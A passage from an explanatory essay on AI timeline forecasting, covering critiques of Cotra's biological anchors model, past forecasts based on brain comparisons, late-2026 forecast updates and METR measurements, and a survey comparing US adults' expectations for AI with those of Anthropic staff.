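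Critics think the method failed and that correcting one number afterwards does not fix it. Averaging several guesses reduces error only if the guesses have some connection to the answer. Nearly all the computation in the evolutionary anchor comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms, and the critics see no reason why worm brain activity should affect how long engineers need to build AI. In their view, an estimate that was much too high balanced one that was too low by luck.

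Alexander's critics also disagree with him about whether AI has changed course since 2020. He thinks progress has mostly followed existing trends, with reasoning at the time of use as a modest exception. His critics regard those reasoning methods as the kind of development Yudkowsky predicted, because the methods let developers get more from a model without a matching increase in training. The two sides disagree partly about how large a change must be to count as a new method.

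Others had spotted weaknesses in the model earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted that such a complicated model could depend on one or two parameters, and gave Cotra's brief treatment of algorithmic progress as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that she had treated uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers, which made the model overconfident. Cotra had given less than a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive as early as the median forecast at the time of Alexander's essay. Using a range of growth rates would have raised the probability of those early dates, whatever brain size the model assumed.

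### Longer and shorter expectations

Comparisons with the brain have sometimes made people think advanced AI is further away than it is, as one might expect if people overrate human intelligence. But they have also led people to expect it sooner.

In the early 1970s Moravec estimated that the brain performs about a trillion operations per second, a million times more than the computers AI researchers were using. His adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec's estimate implied a longer wait for advanced AI than his colleagues expected, so according to him they considered it "horribly pessimistic".

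A few years later, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec used a similar estimate to argue that engineers could close the millionfold gap in ten years and might achieve human equivalence in the next decade. This forecast was much too early. He had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo program, but no such project happened, and he moved his forecast to a later date as AI researchers continued to work with slow machines.

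Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, earlier than most people expected. Cotra's report could move people's forecasts earlier or later. Karnofsky valued it as a reason for readers who thought transformative AI was nowhere close to take seriously the possibility that it would arrive this century. But the report's central date, in the 2050s, was later than someone like Yudkowsky already expected.

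Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were decades away. In 2023 he began to expect them much sooner, after concluding that GPT-4, with about a hundredth of the brain's connections, knew more than any one person. He took the hundredfold gap as a sign that machines might not need as many connections as the brain, whereas someone who accepts premise 4 would take the same gap as a sign that machines still have far to go.

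Comparisons with the brain therefore do not consistently bias forecasts towards late dates. Their effect depends on what people already believed and on whether they treat the brain's size as a requirement or as more than enough.

### Forecasts and expectations in late 2026

Forecasters now have other evidence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, no longer needs an estimate of the brain to decide how much computation a milestone requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, first used METR's time horizons for coding tasks. In August they added two alternatives: how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and how fast the companies' revenue is growing. These measures have their own problems; for example, nobody knows what length of task corresponds to replacing a company's programmers. But they come from observations of AI systems,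 so they don't require converting synapses or brain volume into computer operations.

In November the group shortened its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI systems. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all mental tasks will arrive before 2028.

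Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. METR's estimate is uncertain and is compatible with an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The dates from simpler extrapolations in the same post ranged from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

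A larger panel expects a much longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
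- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median date gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, though medians from a group don't combine exactly this way.

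The panel's forecasts differ from the AI Futures Project's partly because the two groups answered different questions. A system could automate AI research without being better than top professionals in every office job, and the panel's definition also requires a commercial product at a limited price. The panel also answered about six months earlier. But Lifland and colleagues give substantial odds that AI will beat top experts in almost every field before 2028, so the two groups disagree about more than definitions.

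One short-term prediction suggests that the panel may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Panel members predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress they expected by December had happened before the survey closed. A few months of evidence about software tasks can't settle whether 2050 is too late for every office job.

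The public's expectations differ even more from those of people who build AI. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared US adults with Anthropic staff. A Korean-language summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, surveyed in August.

| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
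| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own current work | 5% of workers | more than half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover | 28% of workers' time | 75% |

According to PyTorchKR, the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. The survey therefore doesn't show that this gap comes from anthropocentrism, with the public refusing to believe that machines could equal human beings. If members of the public simply thought less of machines, one would expect them to rate current AI lower too. They could still believe that AI will stop improving before it reaches the best human work, but the published results don't show whether they do.

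Sacher and colleagues' results fit a simpler explanation, that the groups have had different experiences of AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. Employees of an AI company probably have better tools, more practice and jobs that suit AI unusually well. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in each. The groups therefore seem to reason similarly about the economy but start from different beliefs about how much AI will be able to do.

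Alternatively, the staff may be wrong. People who believe that AI will advance quickly are more likely to join an AI company, and employees have financial and personal reasons to expect its products to succeed. But they may also know about unreleased systems that justify their confidence. Whether the public's lower forecasts are underestimates depends on what AI can do by 2030. To find out whether anthropocentrism contributes to them, researchers would have to measure people's belief in human superiority separately and test whether it predicts their forecasts after accounting for their experience with AI.
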